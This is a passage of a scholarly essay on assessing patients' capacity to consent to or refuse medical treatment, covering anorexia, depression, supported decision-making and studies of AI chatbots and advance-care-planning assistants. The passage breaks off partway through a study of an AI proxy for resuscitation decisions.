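Pugh distinguishes true capacity, the abilities needed to decide autonomously, from passing the test for capacity. He takes the distinction from Douglas, who used it in 2022 to defend a stricter test for refusals. Douglas reasoned that wrongly judging a patient to have capacity is a worse mistake when the patient refuses a beneficial treatment than when he accepts it. Pugh objects that Douglas leaves out the wrong done to a capable patient whose refusal the doctor overrides. A stricter test can't reduce the first kind of mistake without making this second kind more common.

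Pugh's own proposal, the "quality of evidence" view, is close to a risk-investment scale. Joe must reach the same threshold whether he accepts or refuses. When more is at stake, the assessor has to gather better evidence, which should reduce both kinds of mistake. Pugh illustrates this with the case of Elliot, adapted from an example in the Code of Practice to the Mental Capacity Act. Elliot has agreed to move into a care home on his daughter's recommendation. After a fall, he tells hospital staff that he doesn't want to go back, and the nurses think he may be depressed and confused. A specialist in old-age psychiatry might find that he isn't depressed, which would support his refusal. His daughter might say that the refusal contradicts everything he has told her before, which would be a reason to discuss it with him further.

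Thorough assessments also take staff away from other patients, and they can distress a person or damage his trust in his own judgement. Pugh therefore thinks a basic check may be enough when Joe accepts the operation, but not when he refuses it.

This seems the best of the positions that let risk matter, because once an assessor has examined Joe properly, whether he accepts or refuses treatment no longer affects the result. Den Hartogh says explicitly that a refusal may prompt the investigation, but a patient who turns out to lack capacity lacks it for consent as well. If Joe's doctors found him incapable when he refused, they couldn't rely on his signature if he gave in the next day.

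Some asymmetry remains on Pugh's view. If Joe is below the threshold, the basic check he gets when he agrees to treatment may miss this, while the thorough one he gets when he refuses would probably catch it. A good assessment may also leave doubt about his capacity, and Pugh leaves open how doctors should act on that doubt. A legal presumption of capacity would then let Joe refuse.

Fogal and Schwan (2023) are more radical. According to Pugh, their *Ditching decision-making capacity* proposes abandoning the concept in clinical practice. Doctors could then decide whether to honour Joe's refusal without first judging whether he has capacity. But doctors would still need a reason to treat his refusal differently from his consent, and patients might lose the protection of a rule that doctors must honour a capable person's refusal.

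### When nobody questions a yes

The practical worry about asymmetry is that assessors examine refusals closely and pass acceptances with little scrutiny. Wicclair warned that the standard for agreeing to treatment could fall so low that patients who agree would count as capable "regardless of their mental status". *Dangerous Liaisons?*, an article on psychiatric evidence in the Court of Protection, reports that researchers have long noticed a tendency in some settings to assess capacity only when there is conflict or refusal. In 2013, witnesses told a House of Lords committee of a similar concern about medical settings.

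The article also suggests that this happens because courts award far more in damages when a patient is physically harmed than when someone overrides her autonomy. A cautious doctor therefore has more to fear from a refusal than from an unexamined consent. Guidance can strengthen the habit if it treats capacity mainly as something to check when a patient refuses. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, written for ambulance care, sets out the four abilities as part of dealing with people who refuse urgent help.

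Direct evidence on whether refusing treatment makes a capacity assessment more likely is limited. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* did not examine why staff had assessed these patients, and left the question open. Expert witnesses and committees can describe a pattern, but they can't say how common it is. To measure it, researchers would need to follow patients with similar impairments and compare how often staff assess those who agree to treatment and those who refuse.

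Some clinicians seem to apply a higher threshold when more is at stake. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists in general hospitals in three jurisdictions, several said that a riskier decision requires more capacity. In one case, a woman with anorexia and a swallowing disorder wanted to choose what she ate, and an assessor found that she lacked capacity. After a speech and language therapist explained that the risk of choking on certain foods was lower than people had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The lower risk or the change of assessor may explain the different finding.

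Close scrutiny of refusals doesn't always lead to forced treatment. *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia*, an interview study, suggests that clinicians may apply a different threshold to refusal than to consent, but the patient's refusal stood in all the clinical cases it discusses. It also notes that overriding a refusal might have worse consequences than respecting it.

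One remedy would be to assess everybody, but den Hartogh calls that "paternalistic in the extreme", and it would burden many patients who can obviously decide. A better rule would be to assess patients who show signs of difficulty before they make a choice. If Joe seems lost while the surgeon is explaining the operation, she should check what he has understood before she asks what he wants. She would then have to take his confusion equally seriously whether he was about to accept the operation or refuse it.

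## Emotion, values and harm: what the four abilities may leave out

If the four abilities leave out something that matters, Joe's surgeon could assess him thoroughly whichever answer he gave and still reach the wrong verdict. Most writers accept that a patient needs all four abilities, but critics doubt that they are always enough. These critics usually cite anorexia, severe depression or addiction, where a patient can do well in a capacity interview and still seem unable to decide.

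### Patients who pass the interview

For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (2006), Tan, Hope and colleagues interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents to learn which aspects of a patient's thinking might affect her competence to refuse treatment. The patients also took the MacCAT-T and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scored about as well as healthy people. Yet most of them intended to keep losing weight, and they said that being thin mattered more to them than family, friends, education or life itself. "Although I didn't mind dying, I really didn't want to," one explained, but she said losing weight was the main thing.

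Ten patients are enough to show that this happens, but too few to show how often. Elzakkers and colleagues later assessed 70 women with anorexia, who were 27 on average and had been ill for more than eight years. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* quotes their results. Clinicians judged that 46 of the women had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. On the MacCAT-T, which has figures for 68 of the women, 43 had full capacity and 25 had diminished capacity.

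The interview therefore does detect some of the impairment in anorexia. *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* (van Elburg, Danner and colleagues, 2021), a review of this research, reports that poor appreciation was the main reason for diminished capacity. That fits the complaint in *First, do no harm* that these patients can often list the risks of refusing treatment without seeing that the risks apply to them. *Alexithymia and Treatment Outcome in Anorexia Nervosa* reports that, at follow-up, the women with diminished capacity were still moderately ill and more likely to need inpatient treatment, while those with full capacity had only mild anorexia. This suggests that the interview had picked up a real difference between the patients, although a poor prognosis doesn't prove that someone can't decide.

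The dispute is about the women who pass the MacCAT-T. Tan and colleagues suspect that the test misses something in them. Vollmann (2006), in the commentary *But I Don't Feel It*, calls this finding interesting because in dementia, depression and schizophrenia the test had classed more patients as impaired than clinicians had.

Psychiatrists often share the suspicion. In a British survey, *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% agreed at least slightly that an imaginary patient's anorexia had almost certainly compromised her competence to refuse treatment, although she could understand the risks. But competence can be compromised without being absent. Takimoto (2022), *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, surveyed physicians who treat eating disorders and found that only 23%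 in Japan, 32% in Britain and 35% in the United States thought such patients lacked the capacity to decide.

Severe depression raises a similar doubt. John Smith, a severely depressed man with a treatable form of respiratory failure, refused treatment and died before anyone tried to cure his depression. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* recounts his case. It also reviews research up to early 2012, in which rates of incapacity varied widely.

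| Patients | Method | Lacked capacity or scored as impaired |
|---|---|---|
| 67 inpatients with depression | clinical judgement structured by the MacCAT-T | 31% |
| 96 inpatients referred for ECT | physician's own judgement | 22% |
| 35 inpatients with depression | physician's own judgement | 3% |
| The same 35 inpatients | various MacCAT-T cut-offs | 3% to 20% |

Some of the variation must come from how ill the patients were, but the reviewers suspect that the instrument also contributes. In another study, 40 severely depressed inpatients referred for ECT scored well even on appreciation, and only the 11 with psychotic symptoms scored lower. The MacCAT-T's questions on appreciation derive from American court cases about antipsychotic drugs, where the usual problem was a delusion. A depressed man may have no delusion and may agree that he is ill and that the treatment often works, yet be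 unable to imagine that his own life will ever be worth living. His refusal can also sound sensible. Appelbaum and Roth warned that people can miss a patient's depression because they think, "Just the way I would think if it happened to me."

Addiction differs from the other two because the decision that raises doubt may be to accept treatment. Charland, a philosopher who has criticised the four-ability model since the 1990s, asked whether a person addicted to heroin can validly consent to being prescribed heroin. She may understand the offer perfectly, but if her addiction makes her almost certain to accept, it is unclear what her consent adds. The law on voluntary consent is little help here because it has traditionally focused on pressure from other people.

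### The rule that protects unusual values

Under a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia calls value neutrality, a patient doesn't lack capacity just because other people disapprove of what she values. This makes it hard to argue that a patient lacks capacity simply because she is willing to die to be thin.

The rule protects the Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood and the dialysis patient who would rather die than continue a life she finds unbearable. Most writers apply it by asking only whether the decision is coherent from the patient's own point of view. She must have consistent relevant beliefs and values, be able to rank her aims and revise the ranking as circumstances change, and see which option serves those aims best. The Witness passes because he ranks obedience to God above survival and refusing blood serves that aim, and the dialysis patient passes because she ranks escape from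 suffering above a longer life.

The woman with anorexia passes the test in the same way. She ranks thinness above survival, and refusing food serves that aim. Anyone who thinks that she can't decide but the other two can needs a better reason for the distinction than that most of us respect religion and fear pain but can't see the point of being that thin. Critics have proposed four additions to the standard test, but each is hard to reconcile with the rule in some way.

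### Emotional ability

Charland starts from the premise that people need emotion to care about anything. Someone with no feelings could understand every fact about two treatments and still have no reason to prefer either. He concludes that assessing only thinking leaves out part of what a person uses to decide.

The addition would have the assessor ask whether the patient's feelings still allow her to care about what happens to her and to respond to news about it. This handles some cases of depression well. The bioethicist Carl Elliott describes depressed people who appreciate the risks of a research study but don't mind them. *The ability to value* (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024) takes another case from the psychiatrist and bioethicist Jodi Halpern, in which Ms G refused dialysis after her husband said he was leaving her. Halpern argues that an unrelenting emotion can fix a person's beliefs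 about her future so firmly that evidence no longer affects them. An assessor can look for this by asking Ms G what would have to happen for next year to be bearable, and noticing whether any possible event would count.

But strong emotions often improve decisions. Fear can make people read the consent form, and love for a child can persuade someone to accept a gruelling treatment. Nobody has a principled way to separate helpful emotional influences from harmful ones without first judging whether the choice was good, which a value-neutral test must not do. A test based on emotion could also misjudge autistic people, whose emotional responses may differ from the norm even though they can decide well.

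In his 1998 reply to Charland, Appelbaum wanted to keep the standard low enough for ordinary adults to meet. He thought emotional capacities should stay out of the test until researchers understood their role better and could assess them reliably. His own instrument, the MacCAT-T, takes somewhat more account of emotion than its critics suggest. Under its scoring rules, a patient who denies that treatment might help can get 0 for appreciation if severe depression or mania strongly influences the denial. The rules give little guidance on recognising this, so better questions about how a patient sees her future might achieve much of what Charland wants without adding a fifth ability.

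### Values that come from the illness

Tan and colleagues look instead at where a value comes from. The Witness's value came from his religion, and the young woman's came from her disorder. An assessor who added this test to the four abilities would ask whether a refusal rests on a "pathological value", one caused by a mental disorder. In Takimoto's survey, physicians who thought patients with anorexia lacked capacity put significantly more weight on such values than their colleagues did.

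This separates the two patients in the way most people want, but it does not explain why the source of a value should matter. Suppose a banker discovers painting during a manic episode and still loves it ten years after he recovers. His illness led him to value painting, but that is no reason to stop him retraining as an art teacher. To show that the young woman can't decide, Tan and colleagues would need to show how her value affects her decision-making. The philosopher Demian Whiting replied in 2009 that it doesn't affect the usual four abilities, so it is no evidence of incapacity. His conclusion is hasty because it assumes that only those four abilities matter, but Tan and colleagues still need to explain what else her value impairs.

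Saying that anorexia makes a woman want to be thin is also close to circular, because psychiatrists define anorexia by its symptoms and one of them is an intense desire to be thin. A brain tumour that changed someone's values would be different, because a scan could show the tumour independently of those values. And if valuing thinness were enough for incapacity, every patient with anorexia would lack capacity and nobody would need to interview them. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the same objection to real assessments, that some assessors presume incapacity because the patient has anorexia. Presuming incapacity from a diagnosis is a status test, which the functional approach was meant to replace.

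Hope, Tan and others later gave a more promising account. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. In the same way, a woman with anorexia may feel overwhelmingly that she is fat while knowing that she is dangerously thin. At meals, she acts on the feeling. When her doctor asks why, the only logical reason she can give is that she would rather risk death than gain weight. She may have constructed that preference during the conversation to satisfy her doctor, but an assessor would mark her reasoning as consistent.

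On this account, something like an illusion has taken away the woman's control of her decision, and the assessor can say so without condemning her values. But the account is hard to apply at the bedside, because healthy people also invent reasons when a doctor presses them, and a newly invented preference sounds much like one held for years.

### The patient's own values

The psychiatrist and bioethicist Scott Kim proposed in 2016 that an assessor should ask whether the values behind a decision are the patient's own or out of character for her. If they seem foreign to her, the assessor should ask whether they appeared with a mental disorder or an event connected with it. Appel has suggested a related method that compares a patient's present preferences with her long-standing values. Both methods suit the depressed man who stops his medication and within three weeks wants to die, because his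 family can describe what he cared about a month earlier.

Comparing a patient's present values with earlier ones works badly for anorexia. Many patients fall ill so young that they have no earlier adult values to compare. Some regard the illness as an essential part of who they are, so an assessor who called their values inauthentic would be overruling them about their own identity. A third difficulty is that patients can learn from being ill. A woman who always said she would fight cancer to the end may want to stop after two rounds of chemotherapy because she now knows what it is like. Although her illness prompted the change of mind, it is entirely her own. Kim recognises this and urges great caution, but a cautious assessor will let many of the troubling refusals stand.

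Harcarik and colleagues, who include Kim, have since shifted the question from the values to the person's ability to use them. On their account, a patient can lose this ability at four points:

- She has no relevant values. A severely depressed patient doesn't care whether he lives or dies, and refuses treatment only because he sees no reason to do anything.
- She can't reach them. A patient who wants treatment is so frightened of needles that the fear blocks out everything else.
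- She can't reason with them. A man with schizophrenia agrees to a pacemaker whenever a reassuring senior cardiologist asks, and refuses whenever a junior doctor comes to take him to the operating room.
- She can't act on them. Someone with an addiction decides not to use drugs and then gives in to the impulse.

The impairment must be substantial and must come from some dysfunction of the mind or brain. The second requirement is meant mainly to stop doctors from treating an unfamiliar value as a missing ability.

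This is the most usable of the proposals about values, because it describes faults in how a person decides. English judges have already reached a similar result without a fifth ability. In *Re MB*, the Court of Appeal found that a pregnant woman's panic about needles had temporarily removed her capacity to refuse the anaesthetic. She wanted the caesarean, so the judges could overrule the refusal without disputing her values.

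The proposal handles some patients with anorexia better than others. Van Elburg and colleagues describe an invented patient, Emma, who is 39 and has been ill since she was 15. She doesn't wish to die, but she can't change how she eats, a situation they call "want but cannot". Emma seems to have values that she can't act on, so she might lack the ability to value. The young woman who refuses treatment because she puts thinness above everything seems to have values, know what they are, reason from them and act on them. She passes again unless the assessor can show that the illness is blocking other things she cares about.

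Addiction shows how much depends on the word "substantial". Harcarik and colleagues accept that most people with addictions remain competent even though they act against their own better judgement. They don't specify a threshold and leave it to the assessor's experience. This is no vaguer than how understanding or reasoning is usually assessed, but assessors already disagree most about abilities that have no clear standard.

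### Looking directly at harm

Culver and Gert would let the assessor consider the choice itself. They discuss a woman with severe depression that no other treatment has relieved. She refuses ECT because the procedure terrifies her, although she once agreed to it and got better. Her reasoning is consistent, and refusing fits her present priorities, since she would rather die than have ECT. Culver and Gert still consider her incompetent, because most reasonable people would judge such a seriously harmful choice irrational.

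Their test would protect this woman and probably let the Witness refuse, since reasonable people today usually tolerate religious refusals. It is much less safe for the patient who stops dialysis. Reasonable people disagree about how much suffering justifies choosing death, and if most of them thought she should continue, she would lose her authority to decide for being in the minority, even though value neutrality exists to protect people like her.

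The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins has tried to take harm into account without giving the majority so much power. As Harcarik and colleagues summarise her proposal, a patient who has the four abilities can still lack capacity if there is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake about her own good and she also has a condition known to make people more prone to such mistakes.

The second condition protects a dialysis patient of sound mind, however strange her choice looks. It also handles anorexia better than the "pathological values" test does, because the assessor needn't show that the illness caused a particular value or explain how. Good evidence that people with anorexia often misjudge their own interests would be enough. The weakness is in the first condition. If the dialysis patient is also depressed, the outcome depends on whether dying would be a mistake for her, and her doctors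 may be no better able to judge that than she is. Saks's question about who defines harm arises again, although only for patients with a relevant disorder, who would have less protection for unpopular values than everyone else.

Hawkins at least says openly that she would base capacity partly on welfare, whereas Harcarik and colleagues want it to reflect autonomy alone. Anyone who accepts the sovereignty argument will side with Harcarik and colleagues, and must then accept that some people may have full authority to starve themselves.

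### More than one kind of capacity to refuse

All four additions would make it harder to have capacity. Navin, Brummett and Wasserman (2022) argue that it should be easier, because the usual test wrongly denies a say to some patients who know very well what they don't want. They call the usual standard comparative capacity, which requires the patient to understand and weigh all the options. They add two other kinds, either of which is enough for a refusal. A patient has burdens-based capacity if every treatment on offer involves some burden to which she has an overriding objection. She has goals-based capacity if she has an overriding goal that treatment would defeat.

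Suppose Mr Doyle's dementia had progressed so far that he could no longer compare the operation with the stent. He still knew that the operation meant a week in hospital, and each time he was asked, he said he would never spend another night there after what happened to Jean. He would fail the usual test on reasoning, and a surrogate would decide. On the burdens-based account, his refusal of the operation could stand, because no comparison would change his answer. The assessor would spend less time on percentages and more on finding out whether he knows what he is objecting to and whether the objection outweighs everything else for him.

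This fits how many people decide. It also reverses the familiar asymmetry, since Mr Doyle might be competent to refuse an operation but not to accept it. But the woman with anorexia has an overriding objection to gaining weight, which every effective treatment involves. On its own, burdens-based capacity would give her refusal more protection than it has now. Anyone who adopts it but still wants to treat her against her will would also need one of the four additions or a strict view of what she must appreciate.

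Fogal and Schwan sympathise with the proposal but think it extends the usual model only modestly. Each kind of capacity still consists of the same abilities, in different types and amounts, and a yes-or-no judgement about capacity still settles who decides.

### Giving up the verdict

Fogal and Schwan would drop that yes-or-no judgment. They argue from two invented patients, Hansel and Gretel. Both are 40, have a history of moderate paranoia and mania, and were hospitalized with sepsis from an infected toe. Antibiotics have cleared the sepsis, and doctors recommend removing the toe. Both refuse, partly because paranoia makes them doubt the doctors and partly because they dislike the idea of losing a toe. They have the same abilities and differ only in that Hansel also has diabetes and a respiratory disease, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, while doctors could treat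 Gretel's.

Fogal and Schwan think that the doctors should accept Gretel's refusal and overrule Hansel's. Doctors using a sliding scale would get that result by judging that she has capacity and he lacks it. But his decision is just as much his own as hers is. The difference is that his doctors have a stronger reason to protect him. They reach the verdict "lacks capacity" by weighing his autonomy against his welfare, a step they haven't written down, so they can't then offer that verdict as their reason for overruling him.

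One could avoid this by using the same threshold for both patients. Fogal and Schwan reply that no single threshold would both save Hansel and leave Gretel free to refuse, the same difficulty as with Mr Doyle's cyst and his bowel operation. They invite readers who dislike the example to construct their own pair. But someone who thinks danger should never change how much ability a patient needs will reject every pair, and will say that Hansel and Gretel should both keep the decision or both lose it. The argument therefore works best against people who already accept a sliding scale.

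Hansel's doctor would now record how well he understands and reasons, what each option would probably do to him, how it fits his values, and why these facts together justify overruling him, instead of writing that he lacks capacity. She would consult a psychiatrist or ethicist if necessary. Fogal and Schwan would like a validated scale for degrees of autonomy, so that a fairly autonomous refusal has some weight even when it doesn't prevail. The same method would suit anorexia, where a doctor could acknowledge that a woman understands and reasons well but argue openly that saving her life matters more than respecting her refusal.

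Some doctors seem to think this way already. In *Indications for involuntary hospitalization for refusal of treatment in severe anorexia nervosa*, 48 members of Japanese mental health review boards judged that a patient in a written case had capacity, though most thought it was somewhat impaired. Forty of them still said that her refusal should not be respected. Fogal and Schwan could fairly say that it is better for the boards to give their reasons for overriding her than to look for an incapacity they don't think she has.

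A finding of capacity protects a patient by ending the argument over her decision. Once the dialysis patient is found to have capacity, her doctors may not ask whether her suffering is bad enough or whether her death would be too great a loss. If they could weigh those questions afresh each time, she would lose that protection when she most needs it, because those are the cases where they would have the most to weigh. Staff also need to know promptly whose instructions to follow, and two doctors who weighed the same reasons could reach different answers.

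Fogal and Schwan give this worry little weight because they think the present system also overrides autonomous patients and fails vulnerable ones. They allow for a level of autonomy above which a patient's decision would always prevail, set where most adults can reach it. That restores a threshold for most people, so the real change would be for patients below it, whose wishes would carry weight out of respect for their autonomy and not only as a guide to what is good for them. This part of the proposal is attractive, but a hospital could keep the verdict on capacity and still adopt much of it by requiring assessors to state how much the danger of the choice influenced them.

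Fogal and Schwan leave the law aside, although they suspect legislators could adapt it. For now, a doctor in London who wrote in the medical notes that Hansel could decide for himself, but that too much was at stake to let him, would give up the Mental Capacity Act's protection from liability.

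## Capacity with help: supporters, plain explanations and AI tools

Before doctors in England and Wales can treat a patient as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help him decide, and those steps must fail. The assessor must therefore find out what the patient can do with help. If Mr Doyle, the widower with bowel cancer and early dementia, can follow the explanation only in the morning, wearing his hearing aid and holding a card with the main facts on it, he still counts as able to follow it. The word "practicable" limits the duty, so a surgeon whose patient is bleeding to death does not have to wait for a speech therapist. When there is time, though, a finding of incapacity made without help is weak evidence that the patient cannot decide.

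A helper can also do too much. If Mr Doyle's daughter explains the operation so forcefully that he only repeats her opinion, the decision is hers, even if he sounds as though he made it.

### Support in place of a test

Some disability advocates would drop the test of capacity. They rely mainly on *General Comment No. 1* (2014), in which the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets the disability convention's article on equal recognition before the law. The Committee distinguishes mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights. It holds that everyone has legal capacity and that a state may not remove it because someone's decision-making skills are poor.

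The Committee rejects the functional test because states apply it in a discriminatory way to people with disabilities, and because assessors who use it claim to know the inner workings of another person's mind. Instead of surrogates, it wants states to offer support, such as a trusted friend, an advocate, help with communication or a plan made in advance. The person may refuse this support. If nobody can discover what she wants after significant efforts, those around her should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their view of her best interests.

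The complaint about discrimination is partly justified. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a healthy man who weighs the facts carelessly keeps the final say, while a man with dementia who weighs them equally badly may lose it. But abolishing the test would not remove the hard cases. The woman with gangrenous feet wants to live and to keep her feet, and no supporter can give her both. Her supporters could treat the refusal as her will, in which case she dies expecting to recover, or treat the wish to live as her will, in which case a surgeon amputates while she protests. To choose, they would have to ask whether she understands that her feet are dead, which is much the same question a capacity assessor would ask.

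*Mental Capacity: Why Look for a Paradigm Shift?* (Ruck Keene, Kane, Kim and Owen, 2023) argues for keeping the concept of mental capacity and focusing on applying it better. That seems the stronger position, partly because an explicit test gives the patient a finding she can challenge. A supporter who quietly interprets what she wants may have just as much power over her but leave a court less to review. Australia and Canada were also cautious when they ratified the convention, and both recorded that they would continue to allow substitute decision-making in some circumstances.

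Even with the test in place, the Committee's idea of interpreting a person's will could improve decisions for people who fail it. A surrogate follows much of the Committee's advice if she asks what Mr Doyle would want and gives little weight to what she would want for him.

### What help achieves

Support protects patients' authority only if it helps them decide, and the evidence on people with dementia is mixed. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, gave the MacCAT-T to 30 people with early Alzheimer's disease and 30 people without it. After adjustment for age, sex and education, the groups differed significantly only on understanding, where the patients averaged 5.08 out of 6 and the comparison group 5.50. The patients did almost as well on appreciation and reasoning. So early Alzheimer's seems to leave people fairly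 able to think about new facts but to make it harder to take them in and repeat them, a difficulty that a good explanation might overcome.

The researchers tested this by showing 14 of the patients three visual aids during the interview: a brain scan, a diagram of what the offered drug does, and the drug in its box. The other 16 had the ordinary interview. Patients who tried the aids before the study had all called them helpful, but those who saw them in the study averaged 4.85 for understanding, compared with 5.27 for the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few patients the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Vossberg and colleagues suspect that the scan and the diagram distracted or overwhelmed people.

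Other trials suggest that talking helps more than pictures. Vossberg and colleagues summarise one by Mittal and colleagues, who gave people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment either a slideshow or an improved consent form. Both groups understood the material equally well, but going over it again aloud was associated with higher scores. Palmer and colleagues found no significant benefit from multimedia aids, whereas Rubright and colleagues found in a randomised trial that a memory and organisational aid improved patients' capacity to consent to research. A systematic review by Nishimura and colleagues found longer discussions and better consent forms especially useful.

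These results fit the MacArthur study, in which patients with schizophrenia understood more when the researchers presented one paragraph at a time. An assessor who wants to help Mr Doyle should probably reduce how much he has to hold in his head at once. A card saying "The join could leak, and that could kill you" does this better than a scan of his bowel, which gives him something else to interpret.

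### When the public asks an AI

A chatbot can repeat an explanation as often as a patient likes, at any hour, so it looks well suited to this kind of help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of whether ordinary people benefit. Its 1,298 British participants were not patients, and nobody doubted their capacity. Each read up to two of ten invented medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the person affected. They then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

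The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the NHS website. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a participant involved.

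| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model with a user: mentioned one in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone: chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, and people using the models did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care.

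In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something the model needed, and the user supplied more information later in only seven of those. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, users often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so their lists were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

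The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they read a complete written case that no real patient would supply. An answer also counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. This favours answers that name more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The models were mediocre at judging the level of care needed even when working alone, and the gap on this measure between Llama 3 and its users was not statistically significant.

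Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are long out of date. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it's unclear whether the people using them would also do better. Their own results give reason to doubt it, since neither exam-style questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would do. But the experiment can't rule out that a newer model that asks better questions could fix much of what went wrong.

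An earlier German trial separates the two problems to some extent. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 lay people to judge how urgently a real patient's symptoms needed care, then judge again after seeing advice. The researchers had typed in the symptoms, so no participant could leave anything out. Those who saw ChatGPT's advice were right 54.8% of the time before seeing it and 54.2% after. Those who saw the result from Ada, a purpose-built symptom checker, improved from 53.2% to 64.5%. This was in March 2024, and participants could not ask follow-up questions. Still, the results suggest that a complete description of the symptoms would not have been enough to make ChatGPT useful, and that a more structured tool could help the same kind of people.

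Those models may also have had little room to help. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that average accuracy on such judgements was between 58% and 70% for language models working alone and between 47% and 62% for lay people.

A much larger trial from China may give a better idea of what somewhat newer models can do. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists it as completed, with one group using a language model and the other an ordinary web search. According to Syfrah, another site that lists trials, it began in April 2025 with a target of 6,360 participants, used DeepSeek, and also tested 33 experienced physicians on the same cases.

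Some developers are trying to reduce the first loss of information, from user to model. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Americans took their own health questions to two AIs, one that asked about their situation as well as answering and a baseline that rarely asked anything at first. They preferred the first and found it more helpful. But satisfaction is weak evidence of better decisions, as the patients who liked Vossberg's visual aids show.

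People can also be satisfied with advice that is wrong. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, asked 300 people to rate answers to medical questions. Participants trusted AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate about as much as they trusted doctors' answers, and were inclined to follow the inaccurate advice. Kopka and colleagues interviewed 24 users and found that personalised replies and a feeling of social contact increased trust, which may explain why. One of Bean's participants relied on the model because it "seemed pretty confident".

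None of this shows that the participants lacked capacity. They were ordinary adults, and most of the public would fail a test that so many of them failed. But a doctor who leaves a confused patient alone with a chatbot can't assume that this has helped him. She still has to ask him to explain his options in his own words.

### Help or substitution

When a patient can state a choice and give reasons only with an AI tool's help, the assessor needs to know whether the choice is his. One test is whether he would choose differently if the helper gave the same facts but a different recommendation. Suppose Mr Doyle's daughter explains the operation and the stent, then says she would have the operation, and he agrees. If he would have agreed just as readily had she said she would have the stent, she is deciding for him, but if he would still have chosen the operation, she has only helped him decide.

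This test needs care when the helper is an expert. A surgeon's recommendation is evidence about facts that a patient can't check, so it is sensible for him to reconsider when she changes her mind about his chances. Her change of mind gives him less reason to revise how much he dreads hospital, so the test works best on the part of a decision that depends on the patient's values.

Failing this test doesn't prove incapacity either. Many capable people tell their doctor, "Do whatever you think best." A patient who knows that she is handing over the choice, can say why she trusts this doctor, and could take the choice back has used her authority. The man with schizophrenia who agrees to a pacemaker when the senior cardiologist asks, but refuses it when the junior doctor asks, has not delegated the choice, because his answer depends on who is in the room.

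*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023) discusses a similar distinction, between tools that do a task for us and tools that make us better at it. A calculator multiplies for us without improving our arithmetic. Some proposed AI advisers on moral questions would work out what the user's stated values imply and recommend an action, while others would question the user, as Socrates might, so that he thinks harder. A patient loses nothing by letting a machine do his arithmetic, but if it also decides how many months of life are worth a month in hospital, it has made a judgment that he is supposed to make.

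Some AI tools are designed to help with advance care planning, in which people record what treatment they would want if they lost capacity. *PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes a website with three AI assistants. One interviews users about their values, another answers questions from a database that physicians have checked, and the third reviews the consequences of each option. Twelve people tried the site with and without the assistants, and 11 preferred having them. Participants also rated their knowledge as more complete with the assistants, but the study did not test their knowledge.

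Without the assistants, one participant would probably have accepted every treatment. After learning from them that resuscitation fails more often than it succeeds, the participant decided to refuse everything. This looks like help, because the participant's reason was a fact that would have been just as true if the assistant had recommended resuscitation. Another participant lost confidence after the assistants revealed how little she or he had understood. Hsu and colleagues treat this as a reason to make the assistants more empathetic, but lower confidence may have been the right response.

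*PreCare* also shows a weakness in the test. A tool can steer people without recommending anything, by choosing which facts they see first. If its list of common questions had opened with the people who survive resuscitation and go home, the same participant might have accepted resuscitation. Hsu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having professionals check the material for balance. An assessor applying the test should therefore ask whether the person would make the same choice if shown different true and relevant facts, as well as if given a different recommendation.

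An AI proxy goes further by offering the decision itself. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people in Singapore to train a GPT-4o-based agent that might one day speak for them. Participants told it which activities mattered to them, what they wanted from care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they chose whether they would want resuscitation, saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed.

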